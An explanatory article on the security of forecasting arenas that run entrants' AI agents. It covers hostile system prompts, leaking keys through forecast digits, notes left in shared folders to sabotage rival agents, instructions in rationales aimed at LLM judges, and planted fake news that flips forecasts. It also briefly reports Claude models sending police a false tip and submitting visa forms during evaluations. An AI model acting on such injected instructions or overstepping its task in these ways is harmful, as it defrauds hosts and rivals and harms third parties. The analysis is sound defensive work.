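# Running Other People's AI Agents in a Public Forecasting Arena: Security Risks and Sandboxing

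## How a public forecasting arena runs other people's agents

A public forecasting arena is a competition that scores AI agents on questions about future events, such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a given date or who will win an election. The organiser, or host, publishes the questions, waits for the outcomes and ranks the agents by accuracy. Outside people and teams, called entrants, supply the agents. In some arenas the entrants also run their agents, while in others the host runs them on its own machines and accounts, which means executing instructions written by strangers who may win money if their agents score well.

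Future events make good test material because the answers do not exist yet. A model that does well on an ordinary benchmark may have been trained on the questions, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give this leakage as one reason to compete on forecasts instead. Their arena, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares language models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds the FutureEval bot tournaments three times a year. Prophet Arena, built by researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as a rough probability of the event. Numinous gathers forecasting agents on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays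 participants for AI work. In 2026, Numinous also opened a competition on CrunchDAO, a platform for modelling contests.

The rankings inform public debate about how good AI has become. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for FutureEval's Summer 2026 season and planned 300 to 500 questions, and 274 bots took part. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) pooled the ten best bots into a team and compared it with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, where zero is a tie, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20.03 points. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

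The finding that bots have nearly caught up depends on the leaderboard identifying the right top ten. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the team lost by 12.08 points. If several cheats got into the top ten, the arena would misreport the state of the technology and award prizes to the wrong entrants. One cheat would do less harm because, in the Spring season at least, Metaculus used the team's median on yes-or-no questions, and a single odd forecast among ten barely moves a median.

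Analysts disagree about what ForecastBench's leaderboard shows. The Forecasting Research Institute, which hosts the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scores on market questions, finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

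### One question from publication to score

One question in FutureEval's Spring 2026 season was whether OpenAI would file an S-1 (the registration statement that precedes a US stock-market listing) before March 15. Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots that season, all with the same design.

Each bot started with the question's title, some background and the exact criteria for a Yes. The news service AskNews supplied a summary of recent coverage. A program pasted all of this, with the date, into a fixed prompt and sent it to a large language model such as GPT-5.1. The prompt, which Metaculus has published, tells the model it is a professional forecaster in a job interview. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. On the last line it gives a probability, which is used for the score.

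An agent is a model together with its system prompt, any tools it has, and the program that connects them. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before the question. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, that the program runs when the model requests it. Metaculus's bots were about as simple as agents get, because the search took place before the model was called. In more elaborate agents, the model chooses what to look up, reads the results and searches again.

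Prophet Arena also separates the search from the forecast. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the host adds 20 new events a day from active prediction markets. One model searches for information on each event and collects headlines, snippets, timestamps and web addresses, and the host adds the latest market prices and trading volumes. Every competing model receives the same package, so that differences in score come from reasoning rather than search skill. Each model returns a probability and a short rationale. The host logs both but scores only the probability.

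Then the event happens or fails to happen, and somebody has to record which. In the Numinous competition this step is automatic. According to CrunchDAO's *Numinous*, a question counts as a Yes if the final price of a Yes contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market, is 0.95 or more, and as a No if the price is 0.05 or less. The scorer, which is the program that compares forecasts with outcomes and produces the ranking, can now compute the Brier score:

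Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

Suppose an agent gave the OpenAI filing a probability of 0.30. If the company did not file in time, the agent scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. If it did, the agent scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. Prophet Arena and Numinous use this score, while Metaculus uses its own points scale, on which higher is better.

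Other people's data enters at nearly every step of this sequence. The entrant wrote the system prompt. If the question comes from a market, traders or market staff wrote it, and traders set the price. Anyone with a website may have written the search results. A trust boundary is a point where data that one party controls enters a component that another party controls. A forecasting arena has many of these boundaries even before the host agrees to run anything for an entrant.

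### Four divisions of labour

Arenas differ most in what the entrant hands over.

| The entrant hands over | The agent runs on | Model calls are paid for by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished forecasts | The entrant's machines | The entrant, sometimes with donated credits | ForecastBench, FutureEval |
| The address of a server | The entrant's machines | The entrant | Prophet Hacks (May 2026) |
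| A system prompt and a choice of model | The host's machines | The host | Metaculus's 2024 demo, which did not enter forecasts |
| Program code | The host's machines | The host or the entrant | Numinous, and its competition on CrunchDAO |

ForecastBench's host does not run agents. A team asks for access by email and receives a private cloud folder. Every two weeks, at midnight UTC, the host publishes 500 questions, half from markets and half generated from datasets, and the team has until the end of that day to upload a file of answers. FutureEval doesn't run agents either, but its bots send their forecasts to Metaculus one by one through an API. Such a host only has to protect its accounts and website and safely read files from strangers.

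The host gives up knowing where a forecast came from. In its first bot tournament, in 2024, Metaculus banned any "human in the loop". Owners could not let their own opinion on a question influence the bot, and nobody could preview a bot's answers to open questions and then adjust the bot. To attract entrants with commercial secrets, Metaculus did not require everyone to disclose prompts and designs. It required a written rationale with every forecast, asked prize winners for their code or a description of it, and appealed to the spirit of the competition. These measures would not reveal that an entrant had changed a bot's draft answer from 0.60 to 0.75 by hand.

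Conditions are also very unequal when entrants run their own agents. GreeneiBot2 won in Spring 2026, and its maker says it ran several research services in parallel for each question and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus's own bots, which used one prompt and one news service, had placed in the top ten in every earlier tournament but not in this one. A ranking like this measures the model, the engineering and the research budget together. A host may want that combined measure for some purposes, but it is a poor guide to any one of the three.

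In the forecasting track of Prophet Hacks, a 32-hour hackathon at the University of Chicago in May 2026, Prophet Arena had each team put its agent behind a web address instead of uploading answers. For two weeks, the host's evaluation program sent batches of questions to that address and allowed ten minutes for a reply. Teams paid for the model calls with their own API keys, the secret codes that a provider such as OpenAI uses to identify and bill a customer. *Dr Strange*, the project page of one entry, describes a public address that starts a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whenever the evaluator sends an event.

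The host gains control over timing. Someone who wants to meddle with an agent's answers has ten minutes, compared with a day for a ForecastBench team, and the questions can arrive at any hour. In exchange, the host's program has to connect to addresses that strangers chose and handle any reply, including enormous or malformed ones, or no reply at all. Entrants also take a risk, because anyone who finds an unprotected address can call it and spend the team's money. Prophet Arena also required a public code repository with a script so that the organisers could run each agent themselves in a standard environment. That helps them check a suspicious winner, but the code in the repository may not be the code that answered the questions, and a host that runs the script is executing strangers' programs after all.

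An arena that accepts only a system prompt and the name of a model handles everything else itself. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (Metaculus, 2024) describes the closest documented precedent, a practice page where bot makers typed a prompt with slots for the question, the date and a news summary from the search engine Perplexity. The page sent the filled-in prompt to GPT-4o and displayed a probability and a rationale. Anyone who wanted to use the forecast on the warm-up questions had to copy it over by hand. A scored arena of this type would submit the forecast without a person copying it.

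Here the host can make conditions nearly equal. Every agent gets the same search tool, time limit and date, and the host keeps a log of every run. Entrants compete only on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, and the evidence suggests that the model matters more. Metaculus ran its own bots with a single shared prompt in Spring 2026, and the best averaged 11.32 points a question while the twelfth-best averaged 5.89. Metaculus's *FutureEval*, which reviews several seasons, concludes that prompting alone cannot raise a weaker model to the level of the leading ones, and that a good design around the model is worth about nine months of model progress. Entrants who know this will pick the strongest model on the list, so the host will often pay for the most expensive one.

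Some hidden human help also remains possible. If entrants may edit their prompts while questions are open, they can read the questions and write their own estimates into the prompt, and the model will repeat them. The host can prevent this only by freezing each prompt before publishing the questions it will be used to answer.

Submitted code gives entrants the most freedom and poses the most risk to the host. A prompt can do harm only through the tools that the host attached to the model, but a program can also probe the machine it runs on. Entrants in the Numinous competition write a Python program that takes a question and its deadline and returns a probability. CrunchDAO runs the program in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, network addresses, processor time and memory that a running agent can use. CrunchDAO's *Numinous Crunch Challenge*, the starter package for entrants,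 specifies that the program has no direct internet access and reaches models and search services only through a gateway, a server that the host controls.

Hosts accept this because they get the agent itself, not just its answers. They can ask it any question at any time, and entrants cannot skip the hard ones. CrunchDAO scores a missing forecast as if the agent had answered 0.5. Hosts can also build products from the agents. CrunchDAO combines the best of them into an ensemble that competes on the Numinous network, and Numinous sells the network's collective forecast to traders and institutions. Running entrants' code also lets them compete on private data without receiving a copy, as in a related contest that does not concern future events. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* took submissions from September to November 2026. Entrants sent in programs that predict whether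 an AI system answered a test item correctly, and the platform ran them on responses that it has never released.

A host can also hand the risk of runaway spending back to entrants, as CrunchDAO did in its *Numinous Crunch Challenge*. In version 0.4.1, CrunchDAO paid for the model and search calls of agents in the live competition and told entrants to keep their own API keys out of their code. By version 1.0.1, entrants had to supply the keys, and the competition's instructions recommend storing them as constants in the code. As a result, a runaway agent spends its owner's money instead of CrunchDAO's. But the host's systems now hold working keys from many people, so an attacker who breaks out of one sandbox has more to steal than before.

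### What can be harmed, and by whom

An attack on an arena can damage at least five things.

- Money. The host has accounts with model and search providers, and it has a prize fund. Even where entrants run their own agents there may be credits to take: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate model credits to FutureEval, and bot makers apply for them on a form.
- Credentials. These are the API keys of the host and sometimes of the entrants, along with the passwords that protect the question database and the scorer.
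- Other entrants' work. A prompt or a program may have taken months to develop. A rival's forecast is also worth copying as long as the question is open, which is why Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.
- The ranking. Prizes depend on it, and so do claims about AI progress and, in the case of Numinous, a commercial product.
- Third parties. An agent with access to the web can fill in a form, send a message or flood somebody's server with requests, all from the host's address.

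An agent can harm third parties even when no attacker is involved. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises a report by Anthropic on things its Claude models did unintentionally during evaluations and internal use. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. An agent researching a forecasting question about crime or immigration could come across the same kinds of form, though these incidents did not happen in a forecasting arena.

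Potential attackers of an arena have different goals, and a defence that stops one may not stop another. A vandal wants to make the competition fail, or just to see whether it can fail. The threat of disqualification won't deter vandals, because they don't care about prizes. A free rider wants to use the model for something other than forecasting. If the host pays for every model call, a free rider can submit an agent that does some other job at the host's expense.

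Prize seekers are probably the largest group, and most of them would not think of themselves as attackers. A small difference in score can decide who wins a prize, because Prophet Hacks rewarded only a winner and a runner-up in each track, and the Numinous competition on CrunchDAO pays only entrants in its top ten. Prophet Hacks offered the winner of each track a trip worth up to $2,000. The Numinous competition has a $5,000 pool for its two-month second phase, but the next phase pays out rewards from the Numinous network, which CrunchDAO puts at about $3,000 a day, or some $90,000 a month. Prophet Arena evidently expected some entrants to cheat. Its hackathon rules prohibit gaming or reverse-engineering the leaderboard and the evaluation program, accessing non-public benchmark data, and interfering with other teams. They also bar anyone with inside access to the evaluation from winning a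 prize.

Some attackers are outsiders who never enter the competition. They plant instructions where an agent will read them, on a web page or in a market's description, and hope the model follows them. This is called indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is any text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, and it is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads. The attacker may have a bet on the outcome, or may have targeted AI systems in general and affected a forecasting agent by accident. The host has no control over the author of a web page, who is not an entrant it can expel.

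It is hard to say how often any of this happens in forecasting arenas. Metaculus's analysis of its Spring 2026 season, the rules of Prophet Hacks and CrunchDAO's documentation mention no security incident. This is weak evidence of safety, because a host would not report an incident in rules or manuals, and few hosts have a reason to publicize that somebody cheated them. Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from other kinds of AI evaluation and from agents in ordinary use.

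### An example arena

The example arena used here to work out costs and weaknesses has 300 entrants and 400 questions a season, close to the size of FutureEval in Summer 2026. Each entrant submits a system prompt and picks a model from the host's list. The host runs every agent once on every question, gives it a search tool, and pays for the model and the searches. The agent returns a probability and a short rationale. At the end of the season, the ten entrants with the best average Brier scores win prizes.

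Running each of the 300 agents once on each of the 400 questions makes 120,000 runs a season. Each run combines a stranger's instructions with text from the open web in a model session that the host pays for. The host's staff could read all 300 prompts in a few days, but they could not read all the transcripts. At two minutes each, 120,000 transcripts would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The host therefore has to rely on software to catch problems during runs.

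## What a hostile system prompt can reach

In the example arena, 300 strangers write the system prompts for models that run on the host's account. Most security advice about language models instead assumes that a company writes the system prompt and worries that the model will obey members of the public who type questions or upload documents.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes the usual case of prompt injection. A recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden sentence as an instruction. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which let attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers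 fixed it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

An arena host has a different problem, because the host wants the model to follow the entrant's prompt. Entrants are competing to write the best prompt, so treating the whole prompt as data would defeat the purpose of the competition. The host has to allow some of a stranger's instructions and block others, even when both appear in the same paragraph.

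*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), a study of attacks on AI agents, mostly concerns honest developers, but it rates the danger as much greater when the developer is the attacker. A malicious developer can write a system prompt that plays down security or encourages the model to take risks. An entrant could also bring hidden instructions into the arena unknowingly, by borrowing a popular forecasting prompt. Many organisations reuse system prompts from shared collections, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that a compromised collection can spread such instructions to every agent that draws on it.

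### How models rank the people who instruct them

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem long ago by giving programs different rights. The paper proposed training models similarly, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more privileged source. The system message ranked highest, followed by the user's message and then the results of tools such as web search. OpenAI later added a developer message between the system and user messages.

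Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of party i, counting down from the most privileged party. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the host's instructions take priority over the entrant's, and the host demands a single number between 0 and 1. The model can still follow an entrant's request to start from historical frequencies, but it will ignore a request for a poem because it can't satisfy both parties. However, this hierarchy blocks only requests that conflict with the host's instructions. If the host allows a written rationale and never says that its own instructions are confidential, an entrant can ask the model to copy those instructions into the rationale, and a model that follows the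 hierarchy perfectly will comply.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tasks to train this behaviour. Each task contains a privileged instruction (for example, never to reveal a certain PIN), a gap for a less privileged message, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeyed the privileged instruction. A second model fills the gap by drafting a message that might make the first model disobey, testing it, and revising it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first model then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the replies that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so that the model cannot succeed by refusing everything.

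After this training, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2% of attempts by human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, up from 63.8%, but about one attempt in eight still succeeded. Newer models may do better than GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, but the weakness remains. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can internally give too much weight to the less privileged request. In October 2026, researchers were still proposing new kinds of training data, as in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).

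All this training works against the host if the entrant's text arrives as the system prompt. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn to trust system text even from data not designed to teach this, because the assistant in those data almost always obeys it. A privileged label gives text more influence over the model, whoever wrote it. A model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, with special markers where each party's message begins, so attackers can also forge the labels by putting imitation markers in a prompt. The host's program should remove these imitations before it calls the model.

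The companies that make the models publish how they rank instructions, and a host can never hold the top position in OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of its rules for model behaviour, puts OpenAI's own unbreakable rules first, then system messages, which only OpenAI can supply, then developers, then users. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. OpenAI announced a revised edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct the model within OpenAI's boundaries, and users within the developers'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

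A host that uses OpenAI's models is a developer in this scheme. It can outrank the entrant by writing the developer message itself and passing on the entrant's prompt as a user message. Putting both texts at the developer level is a mistake, because under the 2025 rules a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so an entrant's prompt pasted after the host's rules can override them. Test results from Guo and colleagues also favour separate levels. Training raised the share of developer–user conflicts that the model resolved correctly from 83% to 95%, while the share for system–developer conflicts stayed at 86%.

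A stricter host could quote the entrant's prompt inside its own message and tell the model to use it only as a forecasting method. The quoted text then has only the authority the host gives it. But the model may follow the entrant's method less closely, which would make the contest a poorer test of prompts.

Anthropic's ranking is looser. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude models to treat an operator, meaning a customer who builds on Claude, like a relatively trusted manager, and a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. This treatment depends on a party's role in the conversation, not on what kind of person or company it is. Operators normally give instructions through the system prompt, so a stranger whose text goes there gets a manager's trust. Claude should follow even odd operator instructions if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason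 for them, but give them less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. Anthropic gives operators this trust partly because they accept its usage policies and take responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. In an arena, the host has accepted those policies and the entrant has not, so the host is responsible for what the entrant writes.

A host that lets the entrant write the system prompt can still add restrictions later in the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of unverified text attributed to the operator if it would unlock a behavior, but less wary if it would make Claude more cautious.

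Entrants cannot switch off the providers' firmest limits, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as boundaries that neither developers nor users can override. These limits mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaches of the law, so a prompt that tells an agent to waste the host's search budget or copy a rival's work may violate none of them.

### Secrets, tools and shared files

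A model will sometimes obey the wrong party, so the host has to limit the damage when it does. OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, takes this approach in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. Its advice, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks.

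Prompt injection is first on the list mostly because of practitioners' votes, which counted for three quarters of the ranking. A collection of 7,714 reported incidents counted for the other quarter. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to effective defences, but incident counts would also be low if victims seldom noticed or reported injections. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third and ranked more similarly in the votes and the incident data.

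A hostile prompt can most easily reach the context, which is all the text the model receives during a run. It may include the host's instructions, descriptions of the tools and, in a careless design, an API key or a database password. A secret can leak this way only if it is in the context and the entrant can see something the model writes. Entrants can usually see their own agents' rationales. A host might order the model to keep the secret, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover hidden context, and therefore to keep credentials out of it and never rely on it as the only control over who may do what.

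In an arena that accepts only prompts, following this advice takes almost no extra work. The host's program calls the search service, so the key can stay in the program and out of the model's context. There is also no reason to put other entrants' prompts, unpublished questions or human competitors' forecasts in the context. That leaves the host's own instructions, which the host can publish on its rules page.

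If an agent has tools, a hostile prompt can make it act as well as read. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to each tool could do. He also cites an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista for the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. In an arena, an agent should therefore have only tools that the host would give the entrant. Most hosts would let an entrant run a limited number of web searches, but not send email from the host's address or query the question database.

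A hostile prompt can therefore do harm through a tool only if the tool can do something the entrant could not do alone and no ordinary program checks the request first. A sentence in the prompt that forbids misuse is a weak check, because the model may not follow it. A program that accepts only a search phrase of up to 200 characters, and at most ten searches per run, enforces those limits whatever the prompt contains. The search tool should also not open arbitrary web addresses, because a model can put text into an address and the server's owner will receive it.

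Giving agents no tools is the safest option. Metaculus's own bots and the competitors in Prophet Arena run this way, so their models can't send a query anywhere. But entrants then can't compete on how well their agents search, so a host that cares about that skill has to provide a search tool and accept some risk.

Memory and shared files let one run affect another. Some agent systems keep notes between sessions, and some hosts may store the working files of many runs in one folder to save time. If different entrants' agents share a store, a hostile agent that can read it can copy its contents, and one that can also write to it can leave instructions for the other agents. According to Invicti's summary of the OWASP list, an injection in such a store outlasts the session and affects every later session that reads the store.

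The remedy is to start each run with a new conversation and, if the agent needs files, an empty folder, then delete both when the run ends. The example arena would do this 120,000 times a season, which is easy to automate. Starting fresh also prevents agents from learning from their earlier forecasts. A host that wants to allow such learning can give each entrant a private store that persists between runs, so that a bad note harms only the entrant whose agent wrote it.

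### The number and the rationale

After the run, the host's output parser extracts the probability from the model's text. This is harmless if the parser only reads a number, but dangerous if it executes the text as code or relies on other statements in it. For example, agents in the Numinous competition on CrunchDAO return an event identifier and, optionally, their reasoning along with the forecast. A host that relied on this identifier might record a forecast under the wrong question. It is safer for the host to use its own record of which question it asked.

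Even a numeric forecast needs checking. Many programming languages have a value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. If a parser accepts it as a forecast, the entrant's average score also becomes "not a number", and some sorting programs will then put the entrant in an arbitrary place on the leaderboard. CrunchDAO clips every forecast to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before scoring it and treats an invalid forecast like a missing one, so an entrant has nothing to gain from a malformed reply.

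A fixed format also limits how quickly secrets can leak, but only keeping them out of the model's context prevents leaks entirely. Suppose the host publishes only forecasts with two decimals, and a hostile prompt makes the model use the second decimal as a code. Each forecast then carries one digit, or about 3.3 bits. A key of 50 random letters and numerals contains about 298 bits, so about 90 forecasts would be enough to leak it. If the original forecasts were accurate probabilities, replacing their last digit at random would worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.0017. Without rounding, a computer's ordinary decimal number has around 15 digits, and seven forecasts would be enough.

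The rationale is more dangerous than the number because people and programs read it later. Employees may view it on a web page that lists suspicious runs. If the page inserts the text unaltered, the browser may run a script in the rationale with the employee's access rights. Even an image link can make the browser contact a server the attacker chooses. OWASP's entry on improper output handling now also covers displays that fetch outside material automatically, and terminal windows, where certain character sequences act as commands. These attacks work only if the display interprets the text. Escaping prevents this by replacing special characters so that the browser shows code as plain text. The host should also remove control characters and block remote images. Readers of a public leaderboard need the same protection if the host publishes rationales there.

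A host with 120,000 rationales will be tempted to have another model read them. This judge might look for cheating or grade the reasoning. Like the recruiter's model with the CV, it can be attacked through the text it reads, because an entrant can have the agent write a rationale that contains instructions to the judge. The usual ranking of instructions favours the host, who writes the judge's system prompt, while the rationale arrives as quoted material without authority. But some attacks get past this ranking, and an entrant in the example arena gets 400 attempts.

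This matters more if the judge's verdict affects prizes, because a rationale that deceives the judge can then win money. If the judge reads several entrants' work in one session, one entrant's text can also change the verdict on another. The host can remove most of the danger by showing the judge one rationale at a time, accepting only "flag" or "no flag", and having a person review the flagged runs. A deceived judge can then do no more than miss a cheat. The host's log of tool calls is better evidence of forbidden behaviour than the agent's own account. The simplest design is Prophet Arena's, where the rationale does not count towards the score.

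### Screening prompts before admission

A host can also try to screen out hostile prompts by having a person read each submission, checking it against a list of forbidden phrases, or using a model to classify it as safe or unsafe. David C is especially wary of phrase lists because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

Forecasting prompts are also hard to filter. Metaculus's prompt has the model pretend to be in a job interview, and attacks often use role-play too. A careful entrant will warn the model not to obey instructions on web pages, and that warning will contain many of the words a filter looks for. A hostile prompt, on the other hand, can look harmless. It may tell the model to consult a certain web page for the forecasting method, and the entrant can change that page after the host has approved the prompt. If entrants may edit their prompts during the season,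 the host has to screen every edit too.

Guo and colleagues offer a rough comparison for the error rates of a filter that reads prompts in advance. They tested their trained model on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks on privileged instructions, and it followed the privileged instruction in 91% of the conflicts between developer and user. In harmless variants, where the privileged instruction permitted what the user wanted, the model responded correctly in 90% of cases. These figures measure how well the model itself follows instructions, so a filter could be better or worse.

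Suppose a screening program caught 91% of hostile prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent ones, and that three of the 300 prompts in the example arena were hostile. It would flag about 33 prompts, 30 of them innocent. A person could read those in a few hours. There would be about a one in four chance that at least one hostile prompt got through. If an attacker could resubmit after each rejection, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts got through would be 61%, even if the attacker learned nothing from the rejections. In practice, attackers who adapt to a filter's decisions defeat many filters. The host can make this harder by limiting resubmissions and not revealing which sentence caused a rejection.

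Screening is still worth doing, because most abuse is careless. It will catch the free rider who submits a coding job, the entrant who has left a private API key in the text, and many hidden instructions from a borrowed template. It also takes far less work at admission than during the season, when the same 10% false-alarm rate would produce 12,000 flagged runs and, at two minutes each, 400 hours of reading. David C also recommends keeping logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker usually needs several attempts, and the failed tool calls show up in the log. The host should not give agents more access just because their prompts have passed a filter.

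### The same prompt in different arenas

In a hypothetical attack, an entrant submits a prompt with 400 words of sensible forecasting advice, followed by three requests worded as routine quality control. The entrant asks the model to copy everything above the question into its rationale, include any keys or other entrants' prompts it can find, and leave a note advising later agents to answer 0.5. The prompt passes the screening, and the model obeys it completely.

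| Request | Search tool only | Code and a shared folder | Code and a new, empty folder for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the text above the question | The entrant gets rules that the host has already published | The entrant gets the same published rules | The entrant gets the same published rules |
| Find keys and rivals' prompts | The model cannot read files | The entrant gets 299 prompts and any key in the folder | The model finds nothing |
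| Leave a note for later agents | The model has nowhere to write | Rivals' agents may read the note | The host deletes the note with the folder |

The note in the shared folder could decide who wins a prize. Rivals' agents read it as a tool result, which should have no authority, so most of them will ignore it. Suppose they obey it in only one run out of ten. If the affected questions are typical, a rival whose average Brier score would have been s now gets 0.9s + 0.1 × 0.25, where 0.25 is the score for a 50% forecast. An average of 0.150 worsens to 0.160. An attacker with an average of 0.155 would overtake every rival whose average would otherwise have been between about 0.144 and 0.155. At the top of a close leaderboard, that could be several places, and the only sign in the rivals' records would be some unusually cautious forecasts.

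The host can prevent this and still allow code execution, as the last column shows. But an empty folder does not stop a program from probing the machine it runs on or the network around it. The host needs containers and network limits to prevent that.

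## Instructions hidden in news pages, market text and rivals' rationales

An attacker can manipulate an honest entrant's agent by planting text in the news pages, question or market descriptions, or rival agents' published rationales that it reads. The text may contain a command, such as a line telling AI systems to answer 0.95, or a false claim, such as an invented report of a bankruptcy. The attack works if the model follows the command or treats the claim as true.

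Ranking instructions by authority protects a model only against commands. A model that follows the ranking will ignore an order on a web page. But a forecasting model reads the news to update its forecasts, and no rule about authority can help it identify which reports are true.

Two experiments in autumn 2026 measured how false news affected AI forecasts, but neither tested planted commands. The nearest figure for those comes from human testers, who got past GPT-5-Mini's training in roughly one attempt in eight. That rate probably overstates the danger from a web page, because the testers saw the model's replies and adapted, while someone who plants commands in a page usually gets no feedback.

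### From a planted article to a changed forecast

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) traces false articles through a typical forecasting program. The study used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the program could retrieve only articles crawled before the forecast date. A language model wrote false articles that supported a chosen answer. The hypothetical attacker could add articles to the collection but could not see the program's model, search queries or forecasts.

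The program first wrote five search queries and retrieved the 20 articles that best matched them and the question. The planted articles came up 84% of the time, because text written about a question closely resembles a search for it. The model then rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and dropped those with low scores. This step helped the attacker, since planted articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4. Finally, the model condensed the remaining articles into bullet points, reasoned from them five times and reported the median probability.

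One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. The program gave a probability of 0.15 without planted articles and 0.95 with five of them. The question resolved No, so the Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.90. Restricting an agent to returning a number doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker wants to change that number. A parser that checks for a value between 0 and 1 will accept either forecast.

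Across all the questions, one planted article per question moved 56% of eligible forecasts across 0.5 to the attacker's side, and ten moved 89%. Some of these would have crossed anyway. When Lu and Zhang reran the program, 12% flipped, and five balanced articles on the topic pushed 30% from No to Yes. The forecasters were also weak. They used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the best of them with access to news had a Brier score of 0.184 before any attack. Always answering 0.15, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have earned a better score of 0.127.

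Stronger models were just as easy to mislead. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 stock questions, and tested four of them on 308 prediction-market questions. They placed one fabricated article above four genuine passages. On the prediction-market questions, the article reversed 74% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. Political forecasts reversed most often (88%) and sports forecasts least often (51%). When the article was in the archive but the search did not find it, only 5% reversed.

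A genuine article in the same position changed 17% of market forecasts, compared with 52% for the fabricated one. A model had written each fabricated article to bear directly on the question, so the gap doesn't show that models prefer fabricated news. Real news that was equally decisive should move a forecaster just as far. The models' mistake was giving too little weight to the source. Lu and Zhang's forecaster changed its forecast by 0.21 whether an article was labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

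The models could not reliably tell fabrications from genuine news either. When Zhang and Stadie asked four of them to judge passages one at a time, they flagged 98% of the fabrications as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine news. An event after a model's training looks equally unfamiliar whether it happened or not. When the models were given two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, their rationales usually mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction.

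An attacker also needs the agent to find the article, and thorough research makes that more likely. On 60 of the stock questions, a program that searched once retrieved the article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two systems from near the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. Both systems run eight or ten agents per question, each of which searches several times, and at least one agent found the article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, where the two systems found the article even more often, it reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts it opposed, compared with 31% for the single search. The archives held only a few thousand passages, so an article would have to compete with more material on the live web.

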